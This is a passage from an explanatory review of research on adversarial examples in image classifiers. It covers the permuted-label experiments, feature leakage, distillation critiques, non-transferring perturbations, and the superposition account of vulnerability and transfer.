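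In the permuted set, the robust features should be misleading. With two classes, this follows from the definition of robust usefulness. If a feature has a robust usefulness of γ, the average of y·f(x + δ) is at least γ whatever the adversary does. The new label is −y, so the average product of the feature and the new label is at most −γ. A network can still use the feature to fit the training labels, by learning that whatever looks like a cat is a deer, but this rule will give wrong answers on unaltered photographs. Only features that the perturbation has reversed can help the network classify those photographs correctly.

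Accuracy on the unaltered test photographs was as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. This is a high baseline for the permuted set, because a network that had perfectly learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels would score zero.

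Chance accuracy is less obvious on Restricted ImageNet. Dogs account for 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes, so if the test photographs have the same proportions, always answering "dog" would be right 58% of the time, not far below 64.4%. But a network can't learn to do this from the permuted set. All the dogs there have another group's label, and the photographs labeled "dog" come from a single other group, which makes up at most about a tenth of the set.

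As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made a permuted set with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should carry little non-robust signal. A new network trained on this set got only 5.8% of the test photographs right. It got 65.5% right when the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so it had learned mostly from the visible content. The network trained on the original permuted set scored higher on the true labels (43.7%) than on the shifted ones (16.2%).

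The networks trained on the random and permuted sets still reached 55% and 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. Years of tuning on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs might have inflated the results on those photographs.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the permuted result with their own code. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used a smaller network (ResNet-18) and an l2 limit of 2.5 on the perturbations. The new network scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With an l∞ limit of 8/255, the scores were 23.7% and 40.4%, so this network's predictions matched the visible content more often than the perturbation. Learning from the perturbations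 is therefore easy to reproduce, but whether a network relies more on them than on the visible content depends on the set-up.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment with another architecture, a WideResNet. Under an l2 limit, it reached 77.1% accuracy with random labels and 42.8% with permuted ones. Perturbations that changed just a few pixels gave 54.9% with random labels but only 16.8% with permuted ones.

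Ilyas and colleagues also used the permuted set to test an explanation of transfer, the tendency of perturbations made for one network to fool another. If transfer happens because networks learn similar non-robust features, an architecture that learns well from perturbations made against a ResNet-50 should also be easy to fool with them. The researchers trained five architectures on the permuted set and compared their test accuracy with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the permuted set were also fooled more often. This fits the explanation, but five architectures are few, and similar architectures might share other properties that help with both learning from the perturbations and transfer.

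### Leakage of robust features

A weakness of the random set is that its labels start with no relation to the robust features, so even a very slight push from the attack can create one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The attack can move it by only 0.1, so the feature is clearly robust. If a "cat" label counts as +1 and a "dog" label as −1, and the labels are assigned at random, the average product of feature and label is zero before the attack. The attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards each new label, which raises the average to 0.1.

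A classifier that gives this feature any positive weight will classify every unaltered cat and dog correctly, because their feature values are still 1 and −1. So a small leak of a robust feature into the perturbations could produce high test accuracy.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much accuracy could come from such leaks. Goh adversarially trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten weighted sums of pixels, one for each class, as features. Because these features are linear, Goh could certify by calculation that they were robust within an l2 limit of 0.25. A new linear classifier trained on the random set using only these ten features got 23.5% of the unaltered test photographs right.

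This is a weak lower bound on the accuracy that leaked robust features make possible, since nonlinear robust features might give more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result of Ilyas and colleagues, but their figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The bound doesn't show how much of the 63.3% came from leakage, because the network may have used other features instead of the leaked ones. In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made the random set with perturbations against an adversarially trained network, and a new network trained on it reached 25.2%, which suggests leakage of a similar size.

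Leakage can't explain the permuted result. In the example with cats and dogs, every cat has the label "dog", and the attack only moves the feature from 1 to 0.9. The feature's average product with the new label is −0.9, so a classifier that uses it learns to call cats dogs. Goh found the same on the real data, where the ten robust features gave only 6.81% accuracy on the permuted set, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on the permuted set, but advised caution about the random set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for making the permuted set.

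### The contaminated feature

Goh's other comment concerned the definition of a non-robust feature, which counts a mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one as useful and non-robust. If all the non-robust features of photographs were such mixtures, everything predictive in those features would be robust, and the fragility would come from irrelevant noise.

For example, let r be a feature that always equals the label, and let z be Gaussian noise with variance 1 that is independent of the label. Suppose an adversary can't move r but can move z by 3. The mixture f = (r + z)/√2 has a usefulness of 1/√2 = 0.71. Under attack, this falls to (1 − 3)/√2 = −1.41, so f is non-robust.

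Suppose we build a permuted set from these data by attacking a classifier that uses f. The attack moves z by 3 towards the new label and leaves r unchanged, so r still indicates the old label. In this set r is always opposite to the new label, so a network trained on it gives r a negative weight. On unaltered data, z is pure noise again, and the negative weight on r makes the network wrong more often than right. Engstrom and colleagues argue in this way that contaminated features would have made the permuted experiment fail. Because it succeeded, they consider the experimental result stronger than their formal definition can express.

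The argument assumes that the new network can learn r and z separately. If it could only compute the mixture f, it would give f a positive weight, because f agrees with the new labels on average, since (−1 + 3)/√2 = 1.41. It would then classify 84% of unaltered inputs correctly because of r. A deep network trained from scratch can presumably separate a visible shape from faint noise, so the assumption is reasonable for photographs, but the permuted result alone doesn't prove it.

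### Distillation from the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes over the data, and it then got 63.1% of the test photographs right. This network labeled the 50,000 training photographs, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new ResNet-18, trained only on these unperturbed photographs and their wrong labels, got 49.7% of the test photographs right.

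In a stranger version, Wallace trained a small network on MNIST and used it to label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as digits. It might label a dress as an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels then classified 91% of real MNIST digits correctly.

Wallace describes all of this as distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce an existing network's outputs. A wrong label is still informative if a trained network predicted it, because it shows how that network responds to the image. On this reading, the permuted set works because the ResNet-50 assigns the perturbed images to their new labels, and a network that learns to do the same also picks up some of what the ResNet-50 learned about ordinary photographs.

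Wallace also showed that this can happen without any regularity in the data. A small network learned random labels for 32 random points in a square. A second network, trained only on the first network's adversarial examples with their wrong labels, gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Since the original labels were random, the perturbations could only carry information about how the first network had fitted those labels.

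Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying parameters, because the experiments also work across architectures. It must be copying features, as they had claimed, and those features must be predictive, or copying them would not help on new photographs. If the ResNet-50 were merely oversensitive to a meaningless pattern, the attack would have added that pattern, and the new network would have learned it and done badly on new photographs. They suggest that Wallace's networks also learned predictive features. For instance, a half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and green does help to recognise frogs.

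They also doubt that every set of images labelled consistently with a network is enough to recover that network. Their best evidence is that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool the first network but not others, and a new network trained on images with these perturbations does not learn the original classes.

The two readings are compatible. Wallace is right that learning from images that look mislabelled doesn't by itself show that non-robust features exist, because an image of a horse on grass really is green. The permuted set does isolate non-robust features, because learning from its visible content teaches the wrong class for ordinary photographs, and only the small perturbations can have helped the network classify those photographs correctly. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations too small for people to notice can carry a signal that predicts the class of new photographs,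 and that a network can learn to classify from this signal alone.

This experiment does not measure how much an ordinary network depends on such features. The attack changes an image until the first network confidently assigns it to the new class, which may make the non-robust features much stronger than they are in ordinary photographs. A new network might then learn these features more readily from the altered images than from the originals.

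### Why training on perturbations generalises

Kumano and colleagues have proved, for simple networks, that a perturbation can carry information about the whole training set. In their first analysis, the network has one hidden layer and two classes to separate, the training images are nearly orthogonal to one another, and training goes on indefinitely. An earlier theorem shows that such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary. For a new image z, its answer is the sign of

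⟨S, z⟩, where S = Σ λₙyₙxₙ.

Here ⟨S, z⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching pixel values and adds up the results. S is a sum of all the training images xₙ, each multiplied by its label yₙ and a positive weight λₙ. In effect, the network compares how closely z resembles the positive training images with how closely it resembles the negative ones.

The best attack on this boundary moves an image along S, towards the target label tₙ. A perturbation of length ε then equals ε·tₙ·S/‖S‖, so every perturbation is a faint copy of the same sum of training images. In this sense, the perturbations contain class features even if they look like noise.

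Now train a second network on the perturbed images with the labels tₙ. If the same theorem applies, its boundary is again a weighted sum of its training images, with new weights λ′ₙ, and its answer is the sign of

Σ λ′ₙtₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + ε·(Σ λ′ₙ)·⟨S, z⟩/‖S‖.

The first term comes from the original images with their new labels and the second from the perturbations. In the second term, each tₙ is multiplied by itself and drops out, because tₙ² = 1. All the perturbations therefore push the second network towards the first network's answer. When the labels are random, the contributions from the original images have random signs and largely cancel. For a test image that is weakly similar to many training images, the perturbation term is larger by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of training images, so the two networks agree. They may disagree on a test image that closely resembles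 a few training images and has little in common with the rest.

The theorem covers random labels. Kumano and colleagues treat reversed labels only in an appendix, under the additional assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. The formula shows why they need an assumption like this. If tₙ = −yₙ and all the weights are equal, the two terms are −⟨S, z⟩/N and ε⟨S, z⟩/‖S‖ after division by the total weight, where N is the number of images and S is now the unweighted sum. The second network gives the right answers only if ε is larger than ‖S‖/N, which is how far the images lie from zero along S, on average, in the direction of their own labels. The perturbation must therefore be long enough to reverse the feature ⟨S, x⟩, so the feature has to be non-robust. The theorem's conditions also limit ε, and for orthogonal images of equal length they keep it below this threshold,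 so the simplest version of the theory explains the random result but not the permuted one.

The theory also predicts that a network can learn to classify the standard data from perturbations added to random noise, without the original photographs. In experiments with artificial data of 10,000 dimensions, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images classified 99% of the standard data correctly. Accuracy was lower on real images, at about 30% on MNIST and chance level on CIFAR-10.

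Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop the requirement that training images be orthogonal and the tight limit on ε. Instead, they assume that the hidden layer is very wide, so the parameters hardly move from their random starting values during training (the lazy regime). The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images times their labels, plus a remainder, but the weights now depend on the image under attack, and training images similar to it get larger weights. The remainder becomes relatively small when the images have many dimensions and training is long.

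For random labels, they approximate each of the two networks with an explicit function of the training data. They prove that the networks agree on a test image, with high probability, if the image lies far enough from the decision boundaries of both functions and the functions have the same sign at that image. The theorem holds for any data distribution, but the same-sign condition is close to the conclusion itself, and whether it holds depends on the data. It holds, for example, if the test image resembles the training images of one class and is negatively correlated with those of the other.

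The required width grows at least with the square of the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that would be more than nine million hidden units, before constants and logarithmic factors. A much smaller width may work in practice, since about 100 hidden units were enough in experiments with 100-dimensional Gaussian data.

In both analyses, the signal in a perturbation is a pixel-by-pixel sum of the training images. Deep networks compute far more complicated features, and Kumano and colleagues name this as a limitation of their theory.

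## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the model

The permuted training set showed that an attack on an image classifier can move features that predict the class of ordinary photographs, but not that every attack does. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish two ways a small perturbation could fool a network. The network might give a large weight to a feature that carries no information about photographs, or it might rely on a useful feature that the perturbation can reverse.

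If the network is sensitive to features that don't help predict the label, its vulnerability is a defect of the trained model, and better training (with less overfitting, for example) might remove it. If it relies on features that do help, even a perfectly trained model will be fragile, and making it robust means stopping it from using some of those features.

Retraining can distinguish these cases for a given attack method, because a new network can't learn to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations that change only a useless feature.

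### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran set out to build perturbations of the useless kind. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class. If it is turning a dog into a plane, it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The attack then picks up a predictive feature whether or not it needs one. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18 networks from different random starting values and searched for the perturbed image x that minimises

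L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss, f the network under attack, t the target class, y the true class and fᵢ the ten other networks. The sum is low when f answers "plane" and the other ten still answer "dog".

The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. "New network" means a ResNet-18 that was not used in the search. The last two columns give the test accuracy of a network trained on a permuted set made with each kind of perturbation.

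| Perturbation | Fools f | Fools a new network | Retrained, true labels | Retrained, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they were made for but almost no others. The network retrained on the perturbed images learned from their visible content to label anything that looks like a cat as a deer, and it learned almost nothing from the perturbations.

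Such perturbations exist for nearly every image, but an attack has to be directed to find them. They may also strengthen the predictive features of the true class, because the search favours any change that makes the other ten networks more confident of that class. A perturbed image of a cat, labelled "deer", would then contain extra faint evidence of "cat". This would help to explain why accuracy on the true labels fell so far below the 10% expected by chance.

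Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which the fragility clearly comes from training. Each picture is all black (pixel values of −1) or all white (pixel values of 1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every pixel. The colour determines the label, except that 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses average brightness is as accurate as possible, and it withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel.

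A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels was much more fragile. A change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost all the test pictures. The network was still robust after one pass over the data, and it became fragile only when the data had both noise and wrong labels. To fit a wrong label, it had to give one white picture a different answer from the other white pictures. It could only do this by using the noise, so its output had to change steeply over tiny distances.

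Nakkiran says that these data have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition, and calls the 2019 definition vacuous because every distribution has such features under it. It's easy to construct one for the squares, such as a function that returns the sign of the average brightness if every pixel is at least 0.9 away from zero, and the opposite sign otherwise. Every picture in the data meets the condition, so the function always returns the sign of the average brightness and has a usefulness of 0.8. But among 3,072 pixels, at least one is almost certain to lie within 0.001 of the threshold. An adversary can reverse the function's output by moving that pixel by 0.001, which gives the function a robust usefulness of −1.

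The output of the overfitted ResNet-18 probably meets the definition too, since it presumably follows brightness on most new pictures and reverses under a tiny change. So we can't tell from the definition alone whether fragility belongs to the data or to the model. Retraining is more informative, because its outcome depends on whether the perturbation contains something that helps with ordinary photographs.

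Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which means that repairing the defects of models won't eliminate the problem. Earlier papers had already proved that overfitting and high dimensionality can also produce adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues didn't hold the data solely responsible either, since a dataset may contain fragile predictive features that only some architectures learn. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations, which barely transfer and teach a new network almost nothing, fit the trend in their own comparison of learning and transfer across architectures.

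Some evidence suggests that classifiers can be fragile without useful features, even when nobody steers the attack. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* tested classifiers that separate drones from everything else. For one of three architectures, a new network trained on perturbed images with random target labels did no better than chance, even on further images perturbed in the same way. But those attacks could change every pixel by a quarter of its range or more, about eight times the usual limit. With a limit of 4/255, the new network learned something.

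### How often ordinary attacks use predictive features

Nakkiran's result raises the question of how many ordinary adversarial examples are of each kind. Crawford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a way to sort them. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting values and average the copies' outputs. For each successful attack, they then:

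1. compute the averaged output for the original image and for the perturbed one;
2. measure how far apart the two are with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical probability distributions;
3. divide this by the average distance between the outputs for clean images of the two classes involved.

Suppose the attack makes a network classify an image of a cat as a deer. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output as much as replacing the cat with a real deer would. A score near zero means that their output hardly changes, so the attack must have exploited a peculiarity of one network. Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs.

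The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly.

| l∞ limit | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
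| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, nearly all attacks on the ordinary network change something that its copies also respond to. Most successful attacks at 1/255 do not, though the network still classifies about two thirds of the images correctly at that limit. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a peculiarity of the network often takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a predictive feature, but that attacks tend to use predictive features when the limit is large enough, because these features influence the gradient most during training.

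The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.01 reduces the figure for the ordinary network at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%, and Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Experiments with universal perturbations, which use one fixed change to fool a network on many images, also suggest that the difference is one of degree. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that these perturbations move useful non-robust features but contain a much weaker signal than perturbations made for individual images.

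The results for SAM are better evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. SAM removed many of the adversarial bugs, but it didn't make the shared features any harder to move. The perturbation needed to move them had an average l2 length of 0.38 after either ordinary training or SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

Crawford and colleagues checked their measure in two ways. They repeated Nakkiran's experiment, and accuracy after retraining on the permuted set fell from 33.4% with ordinary perturbations to 7.8% with non-transferring ones. They also applied the random changes used in training (flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts) to perturbed images. A network trained with such changes should mostly use features that survive them. After an ordinary attack with a limit of 16/255, 95.1% of the images kept their target label when changed in this way. Only 3.9% of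 the non-transferring examples kept it, and 85.7% reverted to their original class.

However, the five networks share an architecture, a training procedure and a dataset, so they may also share defects. The measure would misclassify a defect common to all five as a feature of the data.

### Usefulness under other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature can help with supervised classification without being informative in any wider sense. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to training images so that a network learns to associate it with a class. A truly useful feature, they argue, should help under several kinds of training. They test four:

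- Supervised learning uses labels.
- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to restore images after someone has added noise.

Li and colleagues use "feature" to mean a filter that turns one image into another, which lets them train any kind of network on the filtered images. They make robust and non-robust sets with the 2019 recipes and train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, on one of these sets. They then train a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs, using the labels of the same set, and measure its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They divide this accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training reaches with the original images. The final score is the lowest of the four ratios, one for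 each kind of training.

| Dataset | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The last figure should apparently be even lower, because the published results include a ratio of 0.074 for contrastive learning on the non-robust Tiny-ImageNet set. Supervised learning has a ratio of 0.645 on that set, so a network that learns from labels can use the signal in it.

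The reverse also happens. When Li and colleagues made a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 with a contrastive encoder, contrastive learning on it reached 60.0% accuracy and supervised learning only 18.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same architecture. The separation isn't complete. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version of the attack lowered it to 33.2%.

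Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training rather than real features. Their results are striking, but the conclusion depends heavily on what "real" means.

The comparison with a backdoor is misleading in one respect. A backdoor pattern predicts nothing in photographs that the attacker hasn't altered, but the networks trained on the permuted set of Ilyas and colleagues classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

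The design also puts the non-robust set at a disadvantage. An image labelled "cat" in that set may visibly show a ship, whereas the obvious content of images in the robust set agrees with their labels. Nothing in training without labels pushes the encoder to represent the faint signal of a cat rather than the obvious ship, and the linear classifier can only use what the encoder represents.

More generally, a network can fail to learn a highly predictive feature. An encoder trained to ignore changes of colour will do badly at sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones, although colour predicts ripeness very well. If a "real" feature is one that predicts the label over the distribution, failure under another training objective is no evidence that a feature isn't real. If a "real" feature must be useful for many different purposes, Li and colleagues have good evidence that non-robust features don't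 qualify. Their results also support a weaker claim that Engstrom and colleagues could accept, that which non-robust features a network learns depends on its training objective as well as on the data.

### What the robust set still contains

Li and colleagues raised a second objection, about the robust set. Supervised networks trained on that set kept at most about 13% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than the one used in 2019, with an l∞ limit of 4/255. Li and colleagues inferred that robust features alone don't make a network robust, and that part of the vulnerability must therefore come from the model.

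Crawford and colleagues found the same gap but explain it differently. Under attacks limited to 8/255, their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network trained in the ordinary way on the robust set kept 2.0%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, the range that indicates adversarial bugs, so the attacks mostly moved features that other networks trained on the same set had also learned. If peculiarities of the individual network had caused the gap, most of the successful attacks should have been adversarial bugs.

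To see what those features were, Crawford and colleagues repeated the 2019 procedure, but copied features from the network they had trained on the robust set. The resulting images still looked like the photographs they started from, as images in the non-robust set do, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features from a dataset that was supposed to exclude them.

This could happen if robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) offer evidence of this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained a classifier on data in which only non-robust features were useful, and it did well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. Copying a robust feature into an image may therefore also copy the non-robust features that go with it, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way can use those instead.

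Still, with a limit of 3/255, the network trained on the robust set kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. But Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features a network uses depend on both the dataset and how the network processes its input.

### Interference between overlapping directions

Elhage and colleagues suggested a source of vulnerability in the network's own representation, namely the overlap between feature directions in superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the network's reading of feature j is

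aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from any one image.

Suppose a "cat" direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 400 unrelated features. An ordinary picture without a cat contains five of these features, each at strength 1. They add 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the "cat" reading, and the network can cancel this interference by subtracting 0.5 from every reading. If an adversary raises all 400 features by 0.05, a twentieth of their normal strength, this adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 to the reading. That is twice what a cat would add, even if none of the 400 features is related to cats in the data.

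Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. When the features occur together less often, the model packs more of them into the same space, which increases superposition. They trained 30 such models on data that ranged from every feature always being present to each being present a tenth of the time. Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with superposition, except for a dip where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The experiment doesn't completely isolate superposition, because the data changed too, but they argue that rarer features should, if anything, have made the models look more robust.

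In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary models as in the robust ones. Some of the robust models were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could vary only robustness in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, and had to infer superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary, and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But if adversarial training stops a network from using fragile features, the network may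 represent fewer features, which would also make its activations easier to rebuild. Reduced superposition could therefore be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

The interference explanation also predicts that an attack will activate many features at once. In the last stage of the ordinary ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 dictionary features on average, and images under a multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker, one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

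### Why attacks transfer between networks

Superposition doesn't obviously explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. If each network arranged its feature directions at random, a perturbation that exploited the overlaps in one network should fail on another. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) propose that correlations in the data lead networks to similar arrangements.

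Their toy task gives a network numerical evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The true answer can therefore be recomputed after any perturbation, and an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the true one. The network compresses its input x into a few hidden units, h = Wx, and scores each class c by w_c·h. To make class t overtake class s with a perturbation of limited l2 length, the best choice is proportional to

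Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters the hidden units along nearly the same direction that the network uses to score that class. The best attack for turning class s into class t therefore changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), where w_c is the direction for class c. If all the class directions are perpendicular, the change is zero for every class except s and t. For example, suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and the attack turns class 1 into class 2. The attack does not change the evidence for class 3 if its direction is (1, 1)/√2, but lowers it by an amount proportional to √2 if its direction is (1, −1)/√2.

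The perturbations that a standard attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by the formula. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear model and would hold without any overlap. A better test is to vary the number of classes per hidden unit. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

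The transfer experiments varied how evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks trained from different starting values arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When all the classes followed a common circular pattern, so that neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement apart from a rotation, and 98% transferred. A rotation doesn't change the overlaps between directions, so it doesn't change the best attack.

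An independent replication with new code reproduced these toy results, though some numbers differ. In the replication, accuracy with two hidden units fell from 100% to 18.7%. It also found that attacks on networks without superposition follow the formula just as closely but don't reach the decision boundary. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that features which often occur together are arranged to interfere less, but this part of the explanation may need to change. The replication found this arrangement only when the network had spare capacity. In networks without it, such features moved towards a shared direction.

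This mechanism could distort Crawford and colleagues' measure. Copies of a network trained on the same data could arrange their feature directions in the same way and so be open to the same interference. An attack that exploits this interference would be counted as moving a feature of the data, even though it works because the network lacks the space to keep its features separate. When an attack transfers between networks, they have something in common, which may be a predictive feature or a way of packing features together.

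Stevinson and colleagues also studied vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predict how an attack on, say, a truck changes the scores of uninvolved classes such as horse and ship. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The high correlation is less impressive than it looks because, with only two dimensions, an attack that turns "truck" into "car" has to shift the other eight scores in a nearly fixed pattern. Clean accuracy was also only 58.7% with two dimensions, against 89.3% with ten.

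Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) produced the same effect in transformers without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But with weak regularisation, the overlaps between class directions explain little about how attacks on CIFAR-10 work. Interference in earlier layers might still matter.

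### Counter-evidence from adversarial training

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes increases superposition instead. They also use sparse autoencoders, but they count "effective features" with a formula based on entropy. The count is D when D features are equally active, and close to 1 when a single feature dominates.

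Adversarial training increased the number of features on simple tasks, up to doubling it when there were only two classes. With ten classes the number tended to fall, by up to 60%. It also fell in small networks and rose in large ones. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained many features in its deeper layers unless it was made narrower. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it has to lose some of its features.

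Bereska and colleagues describe this as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It contradicts the simple version, in which more superposition always means less robustness. It's less of a problem for a version in which the arrangement of directions matters, since a network could add features while reducing the overlaps that an attack can exploit. The disagreement with Gorton and Lewis may also come from the methods. Ease of reconstruction and an entropy-based count are different proxies for superposition, and the ResNet-18 networks in the two studies were trained on different datasets (ImageNet for Gorton and Lewis, CIFAR-10 for Bereska and colleagues). Bereska and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

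### Where the two accounts conflict

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. The example with 401 coordinates, adapted from Tsipras and colleagues, shows that it isn't necessary. The best classifier in that example is a single weighted sum with nothing in superposition, yet an adversary can fool it on about 89% of inputs. So the two accounts can both be true, and a real network may well have both problems.

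The two papers seem to disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, robustness depends on the function, the distribution and the adversary. Stevinson and colleagues write that the same feature could be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that matter for the decision. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the same feature. A network's reading of "cat", including any interference from other features, is a function of the input. It nearly equals the interference-free version on ordinary photographs but differs from it on perturbed ones, much like the altered brightness function for Nakkiran's squares. Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 definition treats the two versions as different features, one robust and the other not, even if they differ only because the network had too few dimensions to keep its features separate.

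The result from the permuted training set is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from adversarial examples because these contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they report no experiment on this. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, a successful adversarial example still contains more evidence for its original class than for its new class. A network that used this evidence without interference would therefore learn the shifted labels and fail on ordinary inputs. The perturbations could help only a network with similar interference. Useful non-robust features explain the result more directly.

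The accounts also differ on why adversarial training reduces accuracy. Gorton and Lewis propose that robustness requires less superposition, which leaves the network with less capacity. If so, a network with enough dimensions for all its features should be able to become robust without losing accuracy. If accuracy instead falls because the network gives up fragile features that predict the label, the loss should remain however large the network is. Testing this would require changing superposition in a real image classifier while holding everything else fixed, which Gorton and Lewis had no way of doing. Widening the network wouldn't be enough, because a wider network may use the extra space to represent more features.

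## Why the most predictive feature is not always the one learned

Experiments since 2020 show that a network can learn one of two equally useful features better than the other, and can favour the less useful of two unequal ones. Real networks therefore don't follow the simplified model of Ilyas and colleagues, in which "the only distinguishing factor of a feature is its ρ-usefulness". Ilyas and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they build the robust training set, because they expect ordinary training to produce a robust classifier if only robust features are useful.

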